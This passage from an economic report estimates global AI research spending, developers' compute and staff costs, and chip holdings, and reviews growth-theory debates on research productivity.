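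Capital expenditure on data centres is larger still, approaching 1 trillion dollars a year in 2026. Most of the hardware is used for things other than research, but if all of this spending counted as research, AI would account for nearly a quarter of the world's research spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The rest is used for tasks such as ranking posts and advertisements or running AI models for other businesses. These developers also use a large part of their own compute to serve customers.

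This gives a rough upper limit for the research part. Suppose the five leading developers used half of the new hardware and gave half of their share to research, somewhat less than the 60% that Epoch AI's figures imply for Anthropic in 2025. About 250 billion dollars of a trillion-dollar purchase would then serve their research. If the equipment lasted five years, it would add about 50 billion dollars a year to research costs, with the later years falling well after 2026. Other companies' research use would add to this, but data-centre buildings last longer than chips, so their cost is spread over more years.

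### Following the money from investor to chip maker

The same money can appear in several of these figures as it moves between companies. For example, an investor buys 100 million dollars' worth of new shares in an AI developer. Over the next year, the developer pays 20 million to its researchers, 50 million to rent chips for research and 30 million to rent chips that serve customers. The first two payments make up its research expense of 70 million dollars.

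The cloud provider that rents out the chips has spent 200 million dollars on a data centre with a five-year life, so it records 40 million a year in depreciation. The 80 million in rent covers that depreciation, along with electricity, staff and profit. The provider paid 120 million of the 200 million to a chip maker, which spends 20 million designing its next chip.

| Payment or purchase | Amount (million dollars) | Where it appears | Is it AI research spending? |
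|---|---|---|---|
| Investor buys shares in the developer | 100 | Venture capital | No |
| Developer pays its researchers | 20 | Developer's research expense | Yes |
| Developer rents chips for research | 50 | Developer's research expense, provider's revenue | Yes |
| Developer rents chips for customers | 30 | Developer's cost of sales, provider's revenue | No |
| Provider builds the data centre | 200 | Provider's capital expenditure | No |
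| Provider buys chips, as part of the data centre | 120 | Chip maker's revenue | No |
| Chip maker designs a new chip | 20 | Chip maker's research expense | Yes, if chip design counts as AI |

Spending on AI research comes to 70 million dollars, or 90 million with chip design included. Venture capital, cloud revenue, capital expenditure and chip sales added together would come to 500 million dollars.

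Adding the provider's 200 million to the developer's 70 million would count the hardware twice, because the developer's rent already pays for its use. Adding the venture capital would also count money twice, because the developer pays for its research with the investor's money.

The chip maker's 20 million is a less obvious case. The price of its chips has to cover the cost of designing them, so part of the developer's rent ultimately pays for chip research, and the two companies' spending partly overlaps. But they have done different research, and official statistics count both. A world estimate that uses those statistics as its denominator should count both too.

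If the developer had built the data centre itself, as Google and Meta often do, it would pay no rent. With the same split between research and customers, its research expense would instead include 25 million dollars of depreciation a year, plus electricity and maintenance. Two developers doing the same research could therefore report quite different spending in a given year because one rents its data centre and the other owns it.

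If the chip maker then used the money to buy shares in the developer, venture capital would rise by the value of the shares, and chip sales might rise too. Research spending would rise only by the amount the developer then spent on research.

### A low and a high estimate

The latest year for which a world estimate makes sense is 2025, because the 2026 data cover only part of the year and a handful of companies. Both estimates below start from the American survey, extend it to 2025, scale it up to the world and add research outside business.

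| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI research by businesses in the US | 89 billion dollars | 140 billion dollars |
| American share of the world's business AI research | 70% | 52% |
| AI research by businesses worldwide | 127 billion dollars | 269 billion dollars |
| AI research by universities, governments and non-profits | 10 billion dollars | 40 billion dollars |
| World total for AI research | 137 billion dollars | 309 billion dollars |
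| Share of all research spending | 3.4% | 7.6% |

For American businesses, the low estimate leaves out the suspicious jump in 2023. It starts from 37.0 billion dollars in 2022 and assumes 34% annual growth from there, the average for 2020–22. The high estimate includes the jump, starting from 65 billion dollars in 2023 and assuming 47% annual growth, the average for 2020–23. Growth could have been slower than either estimate assumes, but the investment boom of 2024 and 2025 makes that unlikely.

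The American share is harder to estimate. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimates that US companies accounted for 52% of company research in nine advanced sectors in 2024, and Chinese companies for 13% (ITIF 2026). The high estimate assumes that AI research is no more concentrated in US companies than this. The low estimate uses 70%, because US companies received 60% of the world's venture capital that year and most of the best-funded AI developers are American.

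These shares don't quite match the survey, because ITIF assigns research to the company's home country, while the survey covers work done in the United States. Dividing the survey total by ITIF's share leaves out some of the work that American companies do abroad, which lowers the result, but the survey also counts foreign companies' laboratories in California, which raises it.

The estimates assume that universities, governments and non-profits do about a quarter of the world's research, as they do in the United States and across the OECD, which comes to about 1 trillion dollars in 2025. They also assume that AI accounts for 1% of this research in the low estimate and 4% in the high one. These percentages are guesses, but this research would have to be far more focused on AI than American business was in 2022 to change the result much.

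The denominator is world R&D spending of about 4.0 trillion dollars, which is the OECD's total for 2024 increased by WIPO's 3.3% real growth and an assumed 3% inflation. That total is at purchasing power parity (PPP), while the estimates of AI spending are closer to market exchange rates. If Chinese companies do a quarter as much AI research as American ones, as ITIF's shares suggest, converting their spending at PPP would add about 35 billion dollars to the high estimate and raise it to about 8.5% of world R&D. But the market rate is probably better for budgets spent largely on imported chips.

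The assumption about American growth matters most. Using the high figure for American businesses in the low estimate, with everything else unchanged, would add 73 billion dollars, while changing only the American share would add 44 billion. A published AI figure for 2024 from the American survey would therefore narrow the range more than better data on any other step.

The rough calculation from the 2,000 largest corporate budgets gives some support to the range. For 2024, the method behind the range gives 95 to 183 billion dollars for business AI research, and the calculation from company budgets gives 135 billion, which is near the middle. This is only a partial check, because both estimates use AI shares from the American survey.

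Both estimates use the survey's broad definition, which covers uses such as the supermarket's strawberry forecasts. Spending on the most advanced general-purpose models is smaller. In 2025, OpenAI's research compute cost an extrapolated 15 billion dollars and Anthropic's cost 4 billion, for a total of about 19 billion. The five leading developers together spent at most about 60 billion dollars on research compute, assuming that OpenAI had about an eighth of the world's AI compute, that the five together had at most half, and that they all used and paid for compute as OpenAI did. Their research compute therefore probably made up between 0.5% and 1.5% of the world's research spending in 2025, excluding salaries.

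AI's share is very likely higher in 2026. If business spending on AI research grew at the same assumed rates for another year and public spending stayed flat, world spending on AI research would be 180 to 435 billion dollars, or about 4% to 10% of all research spending. Even the high figure could be too low, because total research spending at the software companies in the OECD's panel was 23% higher in real terms in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. If AI had made up a fifth of that spending a year earlier and received all of the increase, these companies' spending on AI research would have more than doubled.

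## What AI developers buy with research money

AI developers spend more than half of their money on compute. Most of the compute they use for research goes to experiments, and only a small part goes to the training runs that produce released models. Buying a lot of compute is much easier than hiring a lot of researchers, so AI developers can increase their research input faster than most other industries can.

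### Where the money goes

Epoch AI broke down the 2025 spending of three developers for which it could find enough data.

| Million dollars (share of total) | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | 2,900 (30%), including other costs | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
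| Other | included above | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

The MiniMax and Z.ai figures come from the companies' own filings, but those for Anthropic rest on leaks and some inference. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's total spending by adding a projected loss of 5.2 billion dollars to revenue of 4.5 billion, and counted all reported training costs as research compute. The direct costs of serving customers were reportedly 60% of revenue, or 2.7 billion, and Epoch AI treated all of that as compute. The remainder covers staff and everything else.

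Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 were 12.65 billion dollars, including 7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure, according to its IPO filing, as reported by Almazora (2026) in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*. Epoch AI's estimate of 6.8 billion for compute was close, but its estimate of 2.9 billion for other costs was well below the actual 5.3 billion. Pay in company shares may explain much of that gap, because companies often leave it out of the kind of loss figure that Epoch AI started from. Compute was 58% of Anthropic's costs, compared with 70% in Epoch AI's estimate.

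The share has hardly changed since. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, puts compute and infrastructure at 18.8 billion dollars in the first nine months of 2026, or 55% of operating costs. Without a charge of about 2 billion dollars for matching employees' charitable donations, the share would again be 58%. This figure covers more than serving customers, so it can't replace Epoch AI's estimate of the split between research and serving customers.

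None of these breakdowns has a separate line for data. The cost of generating data falls under research compute, while data bought from other companies probably falls under "other", along with marketing, rent and legal fees. If so, purchased data cost MiniMax at most 27% of its budget and Z.ai at most 15%, and probably much less.

Research takes a smaller share of compute at companies with more customers. It was 95% at Z.ai, 79% at MiniMax and 60% at Anthropic. At OpenAI it fell from about 74% in 2024 to roughly half in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

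OpenAI reportedly spent 16 billion dollars on cloud compute in 2025, so about 8 billion went to research. This is close to the 9 billion projection that Epoch AI cites, and far below the 15 billion obtained by tripling the 2024 figure. Using 8 to 9 billion for OpenAI lowers the estimate of the five leading developers' spending on research compute in 2025 to between 12 and 36 billion dollars, or 0.3% to 0.9% of the world's research spending.

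### What research compute pays for

AI developers spend a minority of their compute budget on final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024 (about $500 million of $5 billion), 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai.

The rest pays for experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training data that models generate), and models that developers never release. A final run can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months, so developers test their ideas on smaller models first. Suppose a team tests 100 ideas on models that each cost 2% as much as the final run, then tests the best 20 on models that each cost 20% as much. The tests would cost six times as much as the final run, or six-sevenths of the total budget.

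The cost of the final training run can be a poor guide to the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably used more to develop GPT-5 as a whole.

Researchers' use of AI is a newer, fast-growing expense. Measured at customer prices, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The cost to OpenAI is probably lower, because customer prices include a profit margin.

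### How the estimates were made

Epoch AI based its OpenAI estimate on documents that investors received in September 2024 and journalists later saw. The documents showed 3 billion dollars for training compute in 2024 and 1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI spent 2 billion on research compute in 2024. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research, so Epoch AI combined them. The documents relied on projections for the last quarter.

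The 500 million dollars for final runs is Epoch AI's own estimate, and most of it is for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at 1.50 to 3 dollars per chip-hour. A run on 65,000 chips for 120 days at 2 dollars per chip-hour would cost 374 million dollars. At the top of all three ranges, it would cost 1.2 billion dollars, still only about a quarter of OpenAI's spending on research compute.

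For MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu took research compute from the companies' documents and worked out the cost of the final runs from the number of arithmetic operations in each:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. For example, a run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations takes about 3.4 million chip-hours on chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 25% utilisation. At 2 dollars per chip-hour, the run costs about 6.7 million dollars.

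Denain and Wu drew utilisation and price at random from plausible ranges 50,000 times to see how much the answer varied. They matched each company's spending with the models it released a quarter later, because a company pays for the research before the model comes out.

The results are sensitive to several of these choices:

- **One video model.** MiniMax's Hailuo 02 accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated spending on final runs, but its cost could be anywhere from 5 to 51 million dollars. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls from 22.6% to 12.2%. That is too low, because the research behind Hailuo is still in the total.
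- **Timing.** Z.ai spent 216 million dollars on research compute in the year to June 2025, and Epoch AI's breakdown puts 183 million of that in the second half. When spending rises this fast, matching it with models from a slightly different period could change the share a lot.
- **Z.ai's own hardware.** The 216 million covers only computing services from other companies. Including Z.ai's own machines would make the final runs' share smaller.
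- **Reinforcement learning.** In this stage of training, a model tries tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes. Denain and Wu give its utilisation as 5–20% in their main text but 1–10% in their appendix. The lower range would make this stage roughly three times as expensive.

These shares also measure spending, not computation. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. Final runs therefore account for a larger share of computation than of spending.

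The finding that final training runs use a minority of research compute seems fairly reliable, since only large errors could overturn it at all three companies. The differences between the companies are much less certain.

### Catching up with fewer experiments

A developer behind the leaders should need fewer experiments, because the leaders have already found out what works. It can learn from their publications, from rumours and from how their models behave, or train its own model on their models' outputs (distillation). Just knowing that something is possible helps a team decide what to try. If followers do need fewer experiments, they should spend a larger share of their research compute on final training runs, and could match an older leading model for a fraction of its original development cost.

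MiniMax's 22.6% fits this prediction. Denain and Wu also point to Anthropic's statement that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. Z.ai is also behind the leaders, but its 12.3% is close to OpenAI's share. The evidence that Z.ai used distillation too is very weak. Andon Labs, which tests AI models, found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identified itself as Claude, but GLM-5 could also have picked this up from AI-written text on the web.

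Three companies are too few to settle the question. The ranges around the estimates are wide, and most of MiniMax's lead over Z.ai disappears without the Hailuo models. The companies also sell different products, and the OpenAI figure is for an earlier year. MiniMax might spend more on final runs because it trains video models as well as language models.

The share spent on final runs is also an imperfect test of the argument. A follower could save on experiments and spend the money on synthetic data instead, which would leave that share unchanged. A better test would compare the full cost of developing two equally capable models, one at a leading company and one at a follower. OpenAI spent 35 times as much on research compute as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Z.ai, but it was also developing more models and larger ones.

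### From dollars to compute

The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital expenditure by about 70% a year, and AI chips have historically provided about 30% more compute per dollar each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At these rates, the compute these companies buy grows by a factor of about 2.2 each year (1.7 × 1.3).

But Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. This differs from the 2.2 figure partly because that figure covers only new purchases, not everything installed so far. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If the stock tripled that year, it started at about 6.7 million and grew by 13.3 million, 2.7 times the amount added in 2024.

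The stock grew faster than the additions because it was still small after the first surge of buying in 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold. If additions grew only 2.2-fold a year from 2026, the stock would still grow about 2.5-fold in 2026, and its annual growth would approach 2.2-fold in later years.

That leaves a gap between 2.2 and 2.7 for new purchases. Several things could explain it:

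- Capital expenditure includes buildings, power equipment and computers for other purposes. If AI chips took a growing share of it, spending on them rose by more than 70%.
- The 30% improvement is a long-run average, and value for money can jump when a new generation of chips arrives, as Nvidia's Blackwell chips did in 2025.
- Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents using their highest 8-bit speed, meaning their speed at low-precision arithmetic. The gain in real work can be larger or smaller.

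Faster growth among smaller buyers is an unlikely explanation. Epoch AI found that the five largest cloud companies raised their share of the world's AI compute from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI estimates the stock of Nvidia chips by dividing the company's revenue among chip models and then using estimated prices to work out how many of each it sold. An error in an assumed price would therefore distort both the estimated number of chips and their apparent value for money.

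More recent data are closer to the simple calculation. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

For developers that rent chips, the rental price matters more than the purchase price, and the two can move in opposite directions. Rents per chip-hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026 because compute was scarce. A developer that tripled its spending while its rent rose by 30% would get only 2.3 times as much compute.

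Long contracts protect developers from some of these increases, but only if they contracted for enough capacity. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, report that Anthropic typically contracts for compute 12 to 18 months ahead. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $5 billion, about half of its compute bill, on short-term capacity at well above its long-term prices. Its compute costs rose 77% from the previous quarter, but the amount of compute it bought probably rose by less because of these higher prices.

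Outsiders can't calculate the exact increase, because Anthropic doesn't disclose how much of its contracted capacity has arrived or is in use. Comparisons over time will also become harder as Anthropic leases more equipment directly, because it will spread those costs differently from cloud rent.

### How many chips the leading developers have

Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 cover chips that developers rent as well as those they or their parent companies own. The estimates include compute used for research and for serving customers.

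| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in total. That is 38% of the 16 million in operation worldwide, assuming chips take three months to go from sale to use. Epoch AI notes that 1 million would be enough for dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once.

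The OpenAI figure is the best supported because the company disclosed the power capacity of its data centres: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are less certain because outsiders don't know how much of the parent companies' compute goes to these laboratories.

OpenAI's compute spending has roughly tripled each year. If each dollar also buys 1.3 times as much computing power as the year before, OpenAI's computing power should grow about 3.9-fold a year (3 × 1.3), very close to Epoch AI's estimate of fourfold growth.

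Holdings of AI chips are much larger now. OpenAI has committed to spending about 50 billion dollars on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Another fourfold increase in its holdings would give it about 7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

Anthropic's accounts also allow a rough update to the estimate of its computing capacity. It spent about 2.9 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the last quarter of 2025 and 9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 3.3 times as much. At constant prices, that increase would have raised its capacity from 1.19 million H100-equivalents to about 4 million. If its short-term compute cost twice as much as the rest, the figure would be closer to 3 million. Some of this capacity came from its competitor xAI, which agreed to rent it the Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

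Chip supply has grown on a similar scale. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips, according to Epoch AI. Those chips were equivalent to 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI's total holdings at the end of 2025.

H100-equivalents may understate the growth in what chips can do. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. The difference matters for research because developers increasingly use agents for their own work.

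### Research that depends on people

In most other fields, pay is the main cost of research, and the supply of researchers grows slowly. A drug company that wanted to triple its research next year would need far more chemists and biologists, who take many years to train. It could hire them from competitors, but the industry as a whole would gain few researchers and pay more for those it had. World research spending grows by only about 3% a year after inflation.

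AI developers face the same shortage of experienced people. In 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered top researchers enormous pay packages. But staff accounted for only 15% of MiniMax's costs and 23% of Z.ai's, so both could greatly increase their research spending without a proportional increase in staff.

OpenAI's research compute grew two- to threefold in 2025, even though a larger share of its compute went to serving customers. No developer could add experienced researchers at that pace for long, so each researcher has more and more compute to work with.

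## How research spending turns into new technology

An AI developer can triple its research input in a year, but that doesn't necessarily triple its progress. Economists have studied the link between research and progress mainly in whole economies and a few older industries, where the records cover decades. In those cases, research input has grown many times over while progress has stayed roughly steady or slowed. One widely used estimate implies that permanently doubling research eventually raises the level of technology by only about 25%. Even so, most estimates put the value of research at several times its cost.

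### Romer's model and Jones's objection

Any number of people can use an idea at the same time. A million office workers need a million computers, but they can all use the same spreadsheet program, which a programmer has to write only once. Romer built a theory of economic growth on this property in his 1990 article *Endogenous Technological Change*, and it helped win him a Nobel Prize in 2018. In his model, companies do research because they expect to profit from it, and each new idea adds to a stock of ideas that later researchers can use.

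Romer assumed that each researcher produces new ideas in proportion to the stock of existing ideas. The growth rate of technology then depends only on how many skilled people do research. An economy that doubles its researchers doubles this rate for as long as it keeps them.

Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected that this prediction conflicts with the record of industrialised economies. If growth rose in proportion to research, a fivefold increase in researchers would have turned 2% growth into 10%. But American income per person has grown by around 2% a year for 150 years, even as research expanded hugely. Jones kept most of Romer's model but dropped the assumption that a bigger stock of ideas makes each researcher proportionally more productive.

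### The idea production function

Jones's version of the model rests on one equation, the idea production function:

growth rate of A = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, S is research input and θ is a constant that sets the scale. Romer's model is the special case where λ is 1 and β is 0, so growth is θ × S.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. Two laboratories racing towards the same discovery make only one discovery between them, so doubling the number of researchers may produce less than twice the rate of progress. A λ of 1 means that nothing is lost to duplication. If λ is 0.5, doubling research input raises the growth rate by only 41% at first, because 2^0.5 is about 1.41.

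The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder the next percentage gain becomes as technology advances. Once technology has doubled, the same research effort yields half the growth rate it did before if β is 1, and an eighth if β is 3.

The long-run result follows in two steps. For technology to grow at a constant rate, the product S^λ × A^(−β) must stay constant. The first factor rises at λ times the growth rate of research input, and the second falls at β times the growth rate of technology, so the two must cancel:

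long-run growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of S

The ratio λ/β is the returns parameter, r, the percentage by which technology eventually rises for each 1% rise in research input. In the long run, how fast technology grows depends on how fast research input grows, not on its level, which is the main difference from Romer's model. If a country's research budget were enormous but never grew, its technology would advance more and more slowly.

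### What a doubling of research buys

*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) puts β at about 3 for the whole American economy if λ is 1. The example below uses 3.1, which makes r about 0.32. If research input grows by 3% a year, technology grows by 3% ÷ 3.1, or just under 1% a year.

Suppose a government doubles research input overnight, and input then keeps growing by 3% a year, as before. The growth rate of technology immediately doubles to 1.9%. But faster progress means further gains get harder sooner, so the growth rate falls back towards its original level.

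| Years after the doubling | Growth of technology per year | Technology compared with the old path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | the same |
| 10 | 1.5% | 8% higher |
| 25 | 1.3% | 15% higher |
| 50 | 1.1% | 20% higher |
| 100 | 1.0% | 24% higher |
| Very long run | 1.0% | 25% higher |

In this model, a lasting doubling of research input eventually raises the level of technology to 2^0.32, or about 1.25, times what it would otherwise have been. At the old pace, the economy would have needed 23 years to make the same gain, because that is how long research input takes to double at 3% a year.

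To hold the growth of technology at 1.9%, research input would have to grow by 6% a year instead of 3%, indefinitely. Technological growth therefore speeds up only if the growth rate of research input rises, so high spending, or spending that grows at a steady rate, is not enough. For technology to keep speeding up, that growth rate has to keep rising.

The boost fades much faster when β is larger. Jones calculates how long growth takes to fall halfway back from 2% to a long-run rate of 1%. This takes 14 years if β is 3, 41 years if β is 1, and 203 years if β is 0.2. With β at 0.2, the boost fades so slowly that a forecast of the next two decades can treat it as permanent.

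Duplication also affects timing. If λ were 0.5 and β were 1.55, r would be the same and the doubling would still eventually yield 25%, but the initial jump in growth would be smaller and would fade half as fast. Long-run data mostly show the ratio of λ to β, so economists often set λ to 1 and adjust only β to fit. This simplification could mislead when spending surges suddenly and briefly, because duplication matters most when many new teams start work at once.

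The example is close to how Jones accounts for actual American growth since the 1950s. Of the 2% annual growth in income per person, he attributes 0.5 points to more schooling, 0.2 points to more people in work, 0.3 points to better use of workers and resources across the economy, and about 1 point to new ideas. He takes r to be one third and research input to grow by 3% a year. Of that 3%, 1 point comes from a growing workforce and 2 points come from a rising share of people doing research. That share must stop rising somewhere below 100%, and ideas would then add only about a third of a point a year.

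Jones calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the value of one third is an assumption. But the calculation shows how growth can look stable for half a century in a model where it should eventually slow. It also allows for research input that grows with technology, as it would if AI systems did the research.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The evidence that β is well above zero comes mainly from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They define research productivity as the growth rate of some measure of technology divided by the effective number of researchers, which they calculate by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. A budget that only keeps up with those wages therefore counts as unchanged. They then test whether research productivity has stayed constant, as Romer's model requires.

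The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Chip density grew by roughly 35% a year from the early 1970s, with no lasting speed-up, while the research effort behind it grew 18-fold. Each researcher in the 2010s therefore contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as a researcher in 1971.

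Those figures imply that β is about 0.2. An 18-fold increase over 43 years is growth of about 6.7% a year, and 6.7 divided by 35 is 0.19. The economy as a whole has to double its research effort every 13 years, an increase of 5.3% a year, to keep growing at the same rate, even though its rate of progress is much lower.

| Field | β, if λ is 1 | r | Eventual gain from a lasting doubling of research input |
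|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 5 | 32-fold |
| US economy | about 3 | about 0.33 | 26% |
| Corn and soybeans | 6 to 7 | 0.14 to 0.17 | 10% to 12% |

Chips are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, but they also have by far the best returns of any field in the table. Research productivity fell a little faster per year in chips than in the economy as a whole, but chips improved so much each year that the fall per unit of progress was tiny. Headlines about the 18-fold increase tend to leave this out. It matters for AI, though the value of r for software is a separate question with its own evidence.

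Bloom and colleagues compared crop yields with research on corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat. For heart disease and various cancers, they measured the years of life gained from lower death rates and found that research productivity fell by a factor of between 1.2 and 25.3. They also found declines in research productivity in the accounts of individual companies. Jones reports that the average β across the cases is about 3, the same as for the whole economy. But β ranges from 0.2 to 7, so the average is little help in predicting its value in a new field.

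### How to count the input

Estimates of how fast research input has grown depend on the choice to divide research budgets by skilled wages rather than consumer prices. Suppose a research budget grows by 6% a year while consumer prices rise by 2% and skilled wages by 4%. After 40 years, research input has grown nearly fivefold if adjusted for prices, but has only about doubled if adjusted for wages.

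Research spending can be adjusted for wage growth, since a general rise in pay buys no extra research. But higher pay may reflect better researchers, in which case adjusting for wages removes a real improvement from the figures. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) adjusts for consumer prices instead for this reason.

Romer's prediction fails under either method. As long as skilled wages rise faster than consumer prices, adjusting research spending for wages shows slower growth in research input, and therefore a smaller fall in research productivity, than adjusting for prices. Bloom and colleagues adjusted for wages, which favors Romer's prediction, and still found a fall. Neither method suits AI developers, because the price of compute follows neither wages nor consumer prices.

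Differences in talent also make researcher counts harder to interpret. Fort and colleagues cite work by Ekerdt and Wu in which research draws in less suited people as it expands, so average output per researcher falls even if ideas are no harder to find. On that account, the decline ends once the share of people in research stops rising. Jones adds that official figures probably miss much research, such as the effort of starting a new company, and that it is unclear which countries' researchers to count because American growth draws on ideas from Germany, Japan and China.

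The blog Nintil raises a narrower doubt about the chip figures. Bloom and colleagues tried several lists of companies, and the versions dominated by Intel show a much steeper fall in research productivity. Intel may have become worse at research while new ideas stayed as easy to find as before. Bloom and colleagues' main estimate lies near the middle of the alternatives, so it seems more certain that productivity fell than that it fell by a factor of 18.

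### How to measure the output

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues challenge the other half of the ratio in a longer critique, *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. They argue that the measured change in research productivity depends on what counts as one idea. If each idea raises the number of transistors on a chip by a fixed percentage, research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, it rose 64,197-fold, because chips were gaining transistors over a million times faster at the end of that period than at the start. A comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* series raises much the same question of why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark.

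Bloom and colleagues concede part of this in their paper. They call their unit a convenient definition and suggest that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" might be a more accurate title. That claim is less striking, and Guzey and colleagues complain that the economists left out the qualification when they wrote for a general audience.

The dispute over units matters less for forecasting than it seems, though, because the equation covers both cases. A β of 1 means that every researcher adds a fixed absolute amount, so the percentage gain halves each time technology doubles. A β below 1 means that absolute gains per researcher are growing. With β at 0.2 and technology up more than a millionfold, the equation implies that these gains grew about 70,000-fold, close to the figure that Guzey and colleagues calculate. Bloom and colleagues are describing the same history of chips.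 For the whole economy, where β is about 3, Jones notes that even absolute gains have become harder to achieve.

The complaint about medicine is more damaging. In that field, Bloom and colleagues switch from percentage growth to years of life, because life expectancy has tended to rise in a straight line. Guzey and colleagues calculate that research productivity would have fallen by a factor of 1.9 if measured with percentages, but risen by a factor of 1.2 on a logarithmic scale, where each extra year takes more ideas than the last. There is no obvious way to choose between these scales, so the medical results should count as weak evidence for a claim about research in general.

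Guzey and colleagues also doubt that studies of single industries can show whether research as a whole is becoming less productive. Research productivity could fall within each field while new fields keep opening, leaving the overall level unchanged. A study of vacuum tubes, for example, would have missed the transistor. Bloom and colleagues respond that research productivity has also fallen in figures for the whole economy, which should include any new fields.

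That answer relies entirely on total factor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. Guzey and colleagues consider it a terrible measure of innovation. Jones himself points out that productivity fell for two decades in Italy and Spain, where the stock of ideas clearly did not shrink, and he attributes the fall to worse use of workers and capital. Official figures may also miss improvements in quality. These measurement problems could have a large effect on r. If research input grew by 3% a year and technology really grew by 2% instead of 1%, β would be 1.5, r would be 0.67, and a lasting doubling of research would eventually raise technology by 59%.

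Fort and colleagues try to get around the problem by studying separately how research turns into patents and how patents turn into growth. They linked American patents to confidential census records on companies from 1977 to 2021. In the aggregate, their data show the familiar pattern, with research spending tripling after inflation while growth in sales per worker stayed flat. But patents per research dollar rose, as did much-cited and unusually novel patents per dollar. A company that raised its research spending by 10% could expect about 2.6% more patents at the start of the period and 4.8% more by 2016.

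Companies whose patents grew faster also saw faster growth in sales per worker, and this second link did not weaken either. But the growth that companies achieved apart from their own patents declined, especially after 2002. Fort and colleagues suggest that companies may now benefit less from one another's ideas, and they mention regulation and market structure among other possible causes. An essay in the magazine Asterisk similarly suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell rather than harder to find.

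This is the best evidence against a simple reading of Bloom and colleagues, but it has limits, some of which Fort and colleagues state. Many ideas are never patented. The estimates show that research and patents move together within a company, but not that one causes the other. Among listed companies, which most earlier research relied on, patents per research dollar fell.

Patents per dollar also differ from what β describes. A rise in patents per dollar is an absolute gain, and with λ at 1 in the equation, it requires only that β be below 1. If patents are the right measure of ideas, the result is hard to reconcile with a β of 3. It doesn't imply Romer's β of 0, because percentage growth in the stock of patents could still become harder to sustain.

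Some of the disagreement therefore comes from forecasting different things. A forecast of economic growth can use an r of about a third as a summary of the past, whatever weakened the link between research and growth, but a forecast of how fast inventions will arrive should probably use a higher r. β seems very likely to be above zero for most fields, but it is much less clear that it is near 3 for technology itself.

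### Does research still pay?

Most economists who have estimated the returns to research conclude that the world spends too little on it, although a fall in research productivity might suggest that it spends too much.

*A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Benjamin Jones and Summers, 2022) estimates the average benefit of all research to society. Averaging across the whole economy avoids having to trace each idea from company to company. If one drug company copies another, or takes its customers without curing anyone new, the gain and the loss cancel in the total.

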